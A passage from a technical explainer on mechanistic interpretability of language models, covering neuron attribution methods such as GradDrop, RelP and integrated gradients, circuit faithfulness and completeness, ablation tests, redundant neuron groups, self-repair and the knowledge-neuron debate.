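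Kramár and colleagues address cancellation with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute scores. Blocking the gradient through the toy MLP would leave T with its direct effect of 0.5, so its averaged score would no longer be zero. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt asking for Barcelona's country, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst-missed neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with later layers cancelling most of what they wrote. Kramár and colleagues' fix for saturation covers only attention, where they recompute the softmax instead of approximating it.

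They worry less about neurons that score too high than about missed neurons, which are harder to find, because patching the top-scoring neurons shows which scores are too high. To check for missed neurons, they suggest patching random subsets of the low-scoring ones, which gives a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be. For neurons scored over many prompts, they recommend plain attribution patching, because the cancellation tends to differ from prompt to prompt.

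### Two replacements for the local gradient

Integrated gradients can also score neurons, with a neuron's activation in place of a function's inputs:

$$\text{IG}_i = (a_i - a_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{a_i^0 + \alpha(a_i - a_i^0)} d\alpha.$$

If only neuron $i$ changes, the integral exactly equals the effect of patching it, so computing it separately for each neuron would be slower than patching. The method saves time only if many neurons change together, and the score then also depends on how they interact. In the toy example, the ten steps that Arora and colleagues use give S a score of 10 instead of 11, because slightly too few of the steps fall in the stretch where neuron 3 is active.

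RelP needs only one backward pass. It takes the gradient from a replacement model, which gives the same output on the current input but holds constant the normalisation divisors, the attention weights, and the factor by which SiLU or GELU multiplies its input. RelP also applies the half rule to gated neurons. The score is $(a_i - a_i^0)\, \partial \tilde m / \partial a_i$, where $\tilde m$ is the metric in the replacement model.

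These constants remove some of the noise in the gradient, but they also hide real effects. A neuron gets no credit for changing which token a later head attends to, and an entropy neuron gets none for acting through the final scale. RelP also doesn't solve the problem with S, because an inactive ReLU multiplies its input by zero.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested how well the score predicts the effect of patching, using 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to name the person receiving an object. For whole MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, and RelP had 0.956. The gap may be much smaller for single neurons, because replacing one activation is a much smaller change than replacing a layer's whole output, and Kramár and colleagues expect gradients to work better on components that small.

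*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compared two methods of scoring single neurons in Pythia-1B, RelP and integrated gradients. The methods agreed on 44 of their top 50 neurons, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both lists. RelP had supplied the candidates for that circuit, which partly guarantees that the circuit's neurons rank high under RelP but doesn't guarantee that integrated gradients would agree.

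### Faithfulness and completeness

A ranking becomes a hypothesis when a researcher keeps the top $k$ neurons and claims that they produce the behaviour. Researchers call such a set a circuit. Let $m(C)$ be the metric when every neuron outside the circuit $C$ has its mean activation, $m(M)$ the metric for the intact model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the metric when all the neurons have their means. Arora and colleagues use two measures, with each $m$ averaged over the test inputs:

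$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $\overline{C}$ is all the neurons outside the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. (This measure is unrelated to the property of the same name, that a neuron's input shares add up to the change in its activation.)

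In the toy MLP, on the input (2, 1), A minus B is 0 for the intact network and −6.5 when all three neurons are set to their means. Keeping only neuron 3 intact gives −1.5, which recovers 5 of the 6.5 difference, a faithfulness of 0.77. Keeping only neurons 1 and 2 intact gives −5, which recovers 1.5 of the 6.5, so the completeness of the circuit {3} is 0.23.

The two numbers add up to 1 because the toy MLP is a single layer and its output affects A minus B linearly. They need not add up to 1 in a deep model. Suppose that either of two neurons is enough to produce the behaviour. A circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but the other neuron still produces the behaviour when that one is ablated. The circuit's completeness is therefore also 1, which is as bad as the score of an empty circuit. Patching one neuron at a time would miss both neurons.

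### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1

Arora and colleagues used these measures to ask which units give the smallest circuits. They took the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and four sets of sentence beginnings:

| Original | Verb | Contrasting input | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
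| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each set, they averaged every neuron's score over 300 training pairs and kept the highest-scoring neurons. They then measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs, using the logit difference between the two verb forms as the metric. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two units.

The hundredfold difference in size between circuits of neurons and circuits of MLP output entries came from scoring with integrated gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is less than 0.05% of the 458,752 MLP neurons that Llama 3.1 8B has at each position. The experiment left the attention heads running, so the 200 neurons account only for the MLPs' part in choosing between the two verb forms, given everything that attention does.

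The highest-scoring neurons were spread across the model's layers, while the highest-scoring output entries were concentrated in the last two. In a circuit of 500 neurons for "The secretaries near the cars", the neurons at "secretaries" and "near" were mostly in middle layers, and those that Arora and colleagues examined responded to the number of a noun. One in layer 17 was active on plural nouns in several languages. Direct logit attribution would have missed all the neurons at these two words. At "cars", the circuit relied instead on very late neurons related to the number of the verb.

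The sparse autoencoders in the comparison had eight times as many features as the residual stream has entries. Neuron circuits matched theirs in sparsity when RelP replaced integrated gradients as the score. RelP improved the neuron circuits considerably and the circuits of MLP-output features slightly, but it didn't improve those of residual-stream features. So which units give sparser circuits depends on the score. The evaluation also favoured the autoencoders in one respect, because a circuit could include an autoencoder's whole error term as a single unit.

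When Arora and colleagues scored neurons on the original sentences alone, without contrasting ones, neurons still gave much smaller circuits than output entries, and RelP still beat integrated gradients, under both mean and zero ablation. In Gemma 2 2B, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than output circuits, and close in size to autoencoder circuits even when the autoencoder had 65,000 features. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern. All these results come from one grammatical task with short, templated sentences, which may be unusually easy to localise.

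### Learning the ranking instead

RelP is no longer the strongest method on the benchmark that supported it. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns the scores by training. At each step, the method picks a random size $k$ and turns the current scores into a soft mask that keeps about $k$ components and moves the others towards their values on a contrasting input. It then adjusts the scores to favour the original answer. Because $k$ varies, one ranking has to work for circuits of every size. Training takes thousands of steps for each behaviour, while RelP needs one backward pass per example.

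On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's secret test set, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95. The score is roughly the average faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, so a circuit that reproduced the model exactly would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits produce a logit difference several times larger than the model's own, which isn't surprising, since the training maximises that difference. A circuit can increase the difference by leaving out components that lower it. *Matryoshka attribution* acknowledges that the score can hide failures at some sizes, and adds a measure of how often small circuits still rank the right answer above the wrong one. The method also did well on this measure, including on circuits of single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

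The paper also cites a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that is relevant to integrated gradients. It shows that any linear attribution method whose scores add up to the output can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to certain local changes. A method's scores can therefore add up correctly without identifying the right neurons.

### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement takes a single step, so Arora and colleagues also studied questions that seem to need two. For example, to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model could first work out that the state is Texas and then recall Austin. They traced 50 such questions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their metric was the sum of the five highest logits, and they kept neurons whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of that sum.

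For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues chose 23 whose descriptions, written by a language model, were particularly meaningful. They sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Earlier work had used trained features to find matching groups in another model. The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. At least one constant changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

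Rescaling the activation of one neuron, neuron 8079 in layer 23, was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions in the dataset. This neuron is in the "say a capital" group, and its description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals".

This is good evidence that the model represents the intermediate step and that some neurons have recognisable roles in it. But the 23 neurons are a hand-picked 9% of the circuit, so the case study doesn't show that the other 234 make sense. The selection rule also excludes neurons with negative scores, such as any that push the output towards "Dallas" or "Houston". Explaining why the model sometimes gets such questions wrong would require those neurons too. A follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automates the description of these graphs.

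### Arithmetic heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, skipped the cheap scores and patched neurons individually. They studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama 3 8B and three other models, with 100 prompts for each of the four basic operations, all of which the model answered correctly. For each prompt they took a second one with a different answer, copied one neuron's activation from it, and measured

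$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r') - P(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r) - P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right],$$

where $r$ is the right answer, $r'$ is the answer to the second prompt, and $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after patching. They ranked neurons by the average of $E$ over prompts.

Since $E$ measures relative changes, changes in tiny probabilities can dominate it. Raising $r'$ from 0.01% to 0.1% adds 4.5 to $E$, while halving the probability of the right answer from 80% to 40% adds only 0.5. A neuron could therefore rank high mainly because it makes a very unlikely answer slightly more likely.

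In the middle and late layers, the model nevertheless needed only the top 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5%, to answer correctly, with the others set to their mean activations. Over 16 layers, that is 3,200 neurons per operation. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation, so Nikankin and colleagues analysed a separate circuit for each of the four operations.

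Many of these neurons respond to simple numerical patterns. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, for example, activates strongly on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Others respond when one operand is even or in a certain range. Neurons that respond to both operands often have value vectors that directly raise the logits of the matching answers. Those that respond to only one operand often write information for later layers instead, so a direct logit score would tend to underrate them.

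An automated test matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one such heuristic, by checking whether the prompts that activated a neuron overlapped with those that fit the heuristic. The required overlap was only 0.6, so many matches are loose. Setting all neurons for one heuristic to zero lowered accuracy on the prompts that fit it from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The effect on other prompts was smaller. The model kept most of its accuracy partly because each answer gets small boosts from several unrelated heuristics.

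Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to a general algorithm like the column addition children learn. When they examined the model's errors, they found that prompts it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons, on average, than prompts it got right, but the neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower. So counting the neurons that should help on a prompt is a worse guide to whether the model answers correctly than adding up their contributions.

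### Averages and single prompts

All of these rankings average over prompts, which favours neurons that help a little on every prompt over neurons that help a lot on a few. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the right answer's logit when the answer is between 150 and 180, which happens on 3% of prompts, and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is 0.09. A neuron that adds 0.1 on every prompt ranks higher, although the first neuron is more useful for explaining why the model answered 158.

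Arora and colleagues found neurons with similarly narrow roles when they scored neurons on 10,000 addition problems, one problem at a time. For each possible last digit of the answer, they found a neuron whose score separated the problems with that last digit from the rest, with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Averaging over all the problems would hide this pattern. Kramár and colleagues likewise saw components that had a real effect on only one prompt in a set, such as those that responded to one particular name. The average they use gives such components little importance.

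Averaging can also cancel effects of opposite sign. Against a mean baseline, the toy network's neuron 3 contributes +5 to A minus B on one input and −5 on the other, which average to 0. Every neuron's average contribution is 0 when the baseline is its mean and the gradient is the same on all inputs, because deviations from a mean average to zero. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, which gives neurons 1, 2 and 3 scores of 1.5, 0 and 5. Arora and colleagues instead define the metric as the right verb minus the wrong one, so a neuron that helps with both singulars and plurals scores positively on both. A neuron that helps on half the sentences and hurts equally on the other half still scores zero.

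Faithfulness has the same weakness because it is a ratio of averages. If the intact model has the same logit difference on every prompt and the ablated value is zero, a circuit that doubles the difference on half the prompts and reduces it to zero on the rest has a faithfulness of exactly 1.

Shilov and colleagues first score neurons separately on each of ten million prompts, without averaging. The score is the absolute value of activation times gradient at the last token, and they keep the top five neurons in each layer. They then look for neurons that appear in these lists together more often than expected from how common each one is. A neuron that matters on only one prompt in 10,000 can still appear in about 1,000 lists. Averages remain useful when every prompt requires much the same computation. When they averaged their scores over arithmetic prompts, the top 40 neurons included between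 61% and 93% of those that an earlier study had identified by a different method.

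## Testing the chosen neurons by removing them

A neuron's score predicts what would change if the neuron were removed. To check the prediction, researchers remove the highest-scoring neurons together and see whether the behaviour persists. They can also keep those neurons and remove the others.

The chosen neurons are **necessary** for a behaviour if it fails without them, and **sufficient** if it survives when only they are left. As Arora and colleagues define them, faithfulness measures sufficiency and completeness measures necessity. A set of neurons can have one property without the other. For example, if two neurons are interchangeable, each is sufficient but not necessary. A neuron that works as a bias, like the toy network's neuron 2, may be necessary for almost every prediction but sufficient for none.

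### Terms add up, but effects may not

In the toy network, removing neurons 1 and 2 together changes A minus B by the sum of their separate effects, because nothing nonlinear comes after the MLP (ignoring the final normalisation).

Suppose neurons J and K in an earlier layer each write 1 along the same direction, for a total $s$ of 2, and later layers turn $s$ into a logit difference. The table shows how much the logit difference drops after each removal, for three functions of $s$ that the later layers might compute.

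| Later layers compute | Without J | Without K | Sum of the two | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $s$, but never more than 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\text{ReLU}(s - 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

J and K have the same terms in every row, always adding up to 2, and only the later layers differ. If the later layers cap the total at 1, which takes two ReLU neurons, either J or K is enough on its own, and someone who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters. If the later layers subtract a threshold of 1 instead, the behaviour needs both neurons, and adding the losses from the two single removals counts the same loss twice.

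The choice of measure can also make neurons look redundant. Many studies measure damage by the KL divergence between the model's prediction $p$ before the removal and its prediction $q$ afterwards:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

The KL divergence is zero if removing the neurons doesn't change the model's predictions. If the model was almost certain of one token, a KL divergence of 0.2 means the token's probability fell to about 82%, and 0.7 means it fell to about half.

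Suppose only two tokens are plausible and three neurons each add 2 to the difference between the tokens' logits, for a total of 6. Removing one neuron gives a KL divergence of 0.01, removing two gives 0.11, and removing all three gives 0.68. Each neuron looks dispensable when removed alone, although the three effects on the logit difference are equal and add up exactly. This is because the model's original prediction is so confident that losing a third of the logit difference barely changes it.

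### Finding groups without choosing a behaviour

Most tests of this kind start from a behaviour the researcher has picked, but Shilov and colleagues first looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly appeared together, then worked out what each group does. They used ten million prompts, half from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web pages, plus about half a million aimed at particular behaviours.

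Starting from each prompt's top five neurons per layer in Llama 3.1 8B, they proceeded as follows:

1. Build a graph with a node for each neuron, leaving out the last two layers, where the scores were less concentrated.
2. Link two neurons if they appeared together on at least five prompts and their count was at least eight standard deviations above what their individual frequencies would predict.
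3. Run the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for splitting a graph into tightly linked groups. A setting called the resolution controls how large the groups are, so they ran it at six resolutions and pooled the results.
4. Take out 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the top five on more than 20% of prompts, and discard any group with more than 128 neurons.

This produced thousands of candidate groups. To test them, Shilov and colleagues took another ten million prompts and set neurons to zero at the last token, within a chosen set of layers that contained members of the group. They applied three tests:

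| Test | Neurons set to zero in those layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | the group | at least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | all except the always-on neurons | at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | all except the group and the always-on neurons | at most 0.2 |

The layer necessity test checks whether the model performs worse without the MLPs in those layers. If it didn't, any group of neurons, even an empty one, would pass the sufficiency test.

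Attention and the MLPs in all other layers keep running during the test. A group that passes therefore accounts only for what the MLPs in the tested layers contributed to the prediction, which may be a small part of how the model arrived at it.

At least one group passed all three tests on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. The figure falls to 8.7% if a single group has to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. Groups of at most 16 neurons were enough for 6.7% of prompts.

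A prompt counts as covered if any of the thousands of groups passes on any of the layer sets tried, so some prompts will be covered by chance. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues built groups from one million prompts in a separate run, then randomly swapped neurons between groups, keeping each neuron in its layer and each group the same size. The real groups covered 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled groups covered 2.9%. A shuffled group could still pass if it contained one neuron that produced most of the effect by itself.

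The same run compared ways of scoring neurons. Activation times gradient gave the 9.9%, the gradient alone gave 6.3%, and the size of the activation alone gave 2.7%, slightly less than the shuffled groups. The shuffled groups have an advantage because they consist of neurons that activation times gradient had already selected. Multiplying the activation by the length of the value vector hardly helped. So a neuron's term can be large without the neuron being important for the prediction, and this seems to be common enough to make a search based on size unreliable.

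About nine in ten prompts remain unexplained. Some predictions may depend on thousands of neurons with small effects, but the method could also have missed small groups. It uses only the last token, and at each resolution it assigns each neuron to only one group, which would split up neurons that take part in several behaviours.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One of the groups helps Llama follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. (The GPT-2 neuron from earlier helped predict "an" itself.) After "Diagnostic services play an", Llama gives "essential" a probability of 75%. With the group removed, its top prediction is "crucial".

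The full group passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of them ended in the article "an". That shows the group is specific to this situation, but not how often it matters there. Shilov and colleagues therefore sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them, and focused on six of its neurons in six layers between layer 2 and layer 14:

| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
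|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing, so nearly all of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers are expendable for this purpose. Removing the six chosen neurons also made little difference on some prompts, such as "to give you an", where "example" completes a stock phrase.

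Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing almost every neuron in the same layers, including those six. If the effects of removal were additive, the other neurons in the larger set would together be making the prediction worse. They may instead be harmless in the intact model and cause errors in later layers only when the six are missing.

Shilov and colleagues then tested every combination of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed. They had already set the other neurons in the six layers to zero, except the always-on ones. Each of the six neurons is in a different layer, so the table identifies them by layer.

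| Members of the group still active | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest, reducing the KL divergence from 4.56 to 0.68 on its own. But removing any one of the six neurons from the full group makes almost no difference. Someone who tested them one at a time would therefore find none of them necessary, although the group is necessary.

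Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". The description fits, but the KL divergence is consistent with two explanations. Later layers may cap the neurons' combined effect, as in the second row of the table for J and K. Or each neuron may add a fixed amount to the logits of words that start with a vowel, and the total may be more than the prediction requires, as with the three neurons that each added 2. Measuring the difference in logits between vowel words and consonant words would help distinguish them.

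Other groups are much less redundant. A group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In one example, a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe" continues "should check the", and the model predicts "Delta". Without the group, it predicts "location". Removing one of the seven, neuron 6134 in layer 23, raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If the model had been certain of a token, a divergence of 7.37 would mean that the token's probability fell below 0.1%. Removing a single neuron is therefore a good way to test this one, but it works very poorly for neurons in the "an" group.

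### What a random control can't detect

Cammarata's essay on "already clean" networks demonstrates necessity with a riddle about *The Lion King*, which Qwen3-32B answers with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons related to the film changes the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves the probability of "Scar" at 91%. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, points out that this result doesn't show how many of the 18 neurons the effect requires, or whether other neurons could produce it. Yavuz studied these questions in much smaller models by testing all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons.

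In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the right capital city from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of removing the selected neurons one at a time added up to nearly the effect of removing them together, and the same neurons mattered on new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons looked like a mechanism for answering questions about capitals.

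Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values on other capital questions, and the logit difference barely changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, typically about 2.5 in size and differing from their average by about 0.12. The model needed these neurons to be on, but there was no sign that they carried any information about the particular city. Zero ablation can't distinguish neurons that act as a constant bias from neurons that carry such information. Comparing with random neurons doesn't help, because most of them aren't important biases. Replacing activations with values from similar prompts is a better control.

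In another experiment, Yavuz asked three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz copied 12 neuron activations from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the run on the full question. On 28 of 32 questions across the three models, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", above the right one. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

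Removing a few of the 12 neurons was usually enough to change the model's preference. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that did so had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. On 17 of the 28 questions, Yavuz found two subsets with no neuron in common that could each change the preference. This was more common when the original preference was weak, as expected, since a smaller change is then enough to reverse it. The number of "necessary" neurons therefore depends partly on how strong the original preference was.

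Changing several neurons together had, on average, about 80% of the effect on the logit difference that the single changes would predict. In the "an" group, by contrast, removing several neurons did far more damage than the single removals suggested. Some of this contrast may come from the measures, because the logit difference doesn't level off when the model is confident. But the tasks and interventions also differ, and Yavuz describes the results as pilot-scale.

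Copying the 12 activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the logit difference, typically by 85% to 92% of its original value, so much of the reduction didn't require information about Simba. But the neurons chosen for one question had little effect on the other questions, so they weren't generic biases like the neurons in the capitals experiment.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

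Redundant neurons do roughly the same thing, but neurons can also cooperate by each supplying a different piece of an answer. The best example so far comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model first adds six and eight to get 14, using much the same machinery as for "6+8=", and later converts 14 to February.

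To locate the sum, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of directions in the residual stream such that copying their content from one prompt to another has a predictable effect on the answer. The sum appeared just after the MLP in layer 18. When they copied this part of the residual stream from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

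They then selected the neurons in layer 18 whose value vectors lie largely within these directions. Let $R$ be the matrix that projects a vector onto them. A neuron qualified if

$$\frac{\lVert R v_i \rVert}{\lVert v_i \rVert} > 0.4.$$

For addition, 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons did. Almost all the neurons selected for questions about months, weekdays and hours were among the same 28.

Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86%. So the 28 are necessary, and nearly sufficient for what this one MLP contributes. Most of the drop to 86% was on problems with two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that their cutoff excluded some neurons needed for those.

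The neurons' activations rise and fall regularly as the sum increases, repeating every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers depending on the neuron. Neurons with the same period write to the same plane of the residual stream, where the angle of a vector represents the remainder after dividing the sum by the period. For example, if the question is what time it will be four hours after 18:00, the sum is 22, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The terms of the period-5 neurons should therefore add up to a vector two fifths of the way round the circle, at 144 degrees. The period-10 neurons should give 72 degrees in their own plane. Periods 5 and 10 can't distinguish 22 from 32, because both sums leave the same remainders, but period 20 can.

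None of these neurons needs a value vector that points to the answer. Two terms of equal length at 100 and 188 degrees add up to a vector at 144 degrees. A researcher who described each neuron by the numbers it promotes would miss this. The additive decomposition is the right tool here, provided that one reads the sum as well as the individual terms.

The two neurons with period 2 show why the sign of a gated neuron's activation matters. One is active when the sum is odd and the other when both numbers are even. Their value vectors point in almost the same direction within the relevant part of the residual stream, but the activation of the "even" neuron is always negative, so the two write in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues set both to zero, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

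The model can compute the right sum and still give the wrong answer. When it got a question about months wrong, copying its sum into an addition problem still produced the correct number 63% of the time. In those cases, the error probably arose later, when the model converted the sum back to a month, a step Feucht and colleagues did not study. They also examined only one model, so other models may add differently.

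### When later layers compensate

Removing a component can also change what the remaining components do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another partly compensated. They saw this even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so might be expected to cause such compensation.

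Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same compensation when they ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes. It was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect. They identified two causes. One is the change in the final LayerNorm's scale when a component is missing. The other is a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase part of what the head writes, like the erasing heads that Janiak and colleagues found.

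It helps to separate two ways in which a later neuron can compensate. Suppose that an early neuron adds 3 to the logit difference.

| | Backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Later neuron's contribution in the intact model | 0 | −2 |
| Its contribution without the early neuron | +2 | 0 |
| Drop from removing the early neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Drop from removing the later neuron | 0 | −2 |
| Drop from removing both | 3 | 1 |

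In both columns, the early neuron writes 3, but removing it lowers the output by only 1. The backup is inactive until the early neuron is removed, while the counterweight offsets part of the early neuron's contribution from the start. The two cases can be distinguished by removing the later neuron but not the early one.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for backups among the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found three heads that copy the right name and eight more that take over if those three fail. Removing the three changes the logit difference between the names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

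Their method measures each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score they computed on the intact model alone. The ranking stopped working when they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, so it doesn't just pick out heads that react to any disturbance.

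Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based only on a component's own behaviour in the intact model can distinguish a completely inactive backup from an irrelevant component. They tested only attention heads, but the argument applies to neurons too. A ReLU neuron that is off has an activation of zero, so all five scores from the previous section are zero for that neuron when the baseline is zero.

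Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that an apparent backup is usually a counterweight. They studied four models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on classifying statements as true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the difference between the "true" and "false" logits.

Instead of deleting the core, they varied its signal gradually. Each statement had a partner that differed only in being false instead of true, or the reverse. With $\lambda = 1$, a core neuron has its normal activation, with $\lambda = -1$ it has the activation from the partner, and $\lambda = 0$ is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later components supported the right verdict. For most of them, the contribution followed a straight line,

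$$E(\lambda) = e + \gamma \lambda,$$

where $e$ and $\gamma$ are constants for the component. (In the full version, $e$ can differ between true and false statements.) Take a component with $e = 1$ and $\gamma = -3$. In the intact model it contributes −2, so it works against the verdict. At $\lambda = 0$ it contributes +1, and someone who had only ablated the core would think that the component had stepped in to help. Yet it follows the same rule throughout, and purely linear later layers would behave this way too.

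Of the 81 components, which included neurons and parts of attention heads, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well. The final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases checked.

The same scale helps interpret zero ablation. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 10 on a true statement and 6 on its false partner. The halfway point is 8, and each unit of $\lambda$ changes the activation by 2. Setting the activation to zero therefore corresponds to $\lambda = -4$, which inserts a very strong signal for "false" more than it removes the signal for "true". If later neurons then respond strongly, that inserted signal may be the cause.

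The evidence comes mostly from one task at one token position. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the 81 components because their output vectors favour or suppress words related to truth, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere. In GPT-2 Small, they examined ten of the heads involved in choosing between names. Seven followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. This conflicts with Gong and colleagues' description of the backups as dormant. Their ranking can't show which description is right, because it measures how much the size of a head's effect grows, and a head that goes from a small opposing effect to a large supporting one would also rank high.

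### Do single neurons store facts?

The best-known claim based on removing neurons is that a language model stores each fact in a handful of them. Dai and colleagues proposed this in 2022 and called such neurons "knowledge neurons". For a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa", they used integrated gradients to find two to five MLP neurons, mostly in the top layers. Setting those neurons to zero made the right answer less likely and left other predictions largely unchanged.

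In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to grammar. They searched BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, for neurons responsible for the choice between singular determiners ("this" or "that") and plural ones ("these" or "those"). The procedure identified the same neuron in layer 9 for every pair with a plural determiner, and the same neuron in layer 10 for most pairs with a singular one. These neurons were as localised as those for facts, and in the same layers. Since the method also finds "knowledge neurons" for grammatical number, it probably isn't detecting something specific to factual knowledge.

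Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

Their main objection is that the effects are too small. Changing the neurons shifted probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a right and a wrong determiner. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which editing the neurons produced the intended new answer 1.7% to 48% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

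Niu and colleagues found a different weakness in ROME, a method that edits an MLP's weights instead of its activations. ROME changes the answer reliably, but the change doesn't spread to related statements. After an edit to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. The researchers conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns", which don't constitute knowledge.

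The small effects are good evidence that two to five neurons are rarely necessary for a fact, but weaker evidence that those neurons don't hold it. Removing any single neuron from the "an" group would also have little effect, even though the group as a whole clearly performs its function. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) mentions work suggesting that several neurons can hold the same fact redundantly, in which case removing a few would leave the answer intact. Yu and Ananiadou's result for Llama-7B also points to redundancy, since setting ten neurons to zero still left the right answer with roughly half its original probability.

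The strongest recent evidence for single neurons concerns "entity cells", which respond consistently to one person or thing across varied prompts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched seven models for these neurons and found them mostly in early layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing an entity cell removed the model's recall of facts about that entity but not about others. For most entities, activating the cell was enough to recover correct facts even when the prompt didn't mention the entity.

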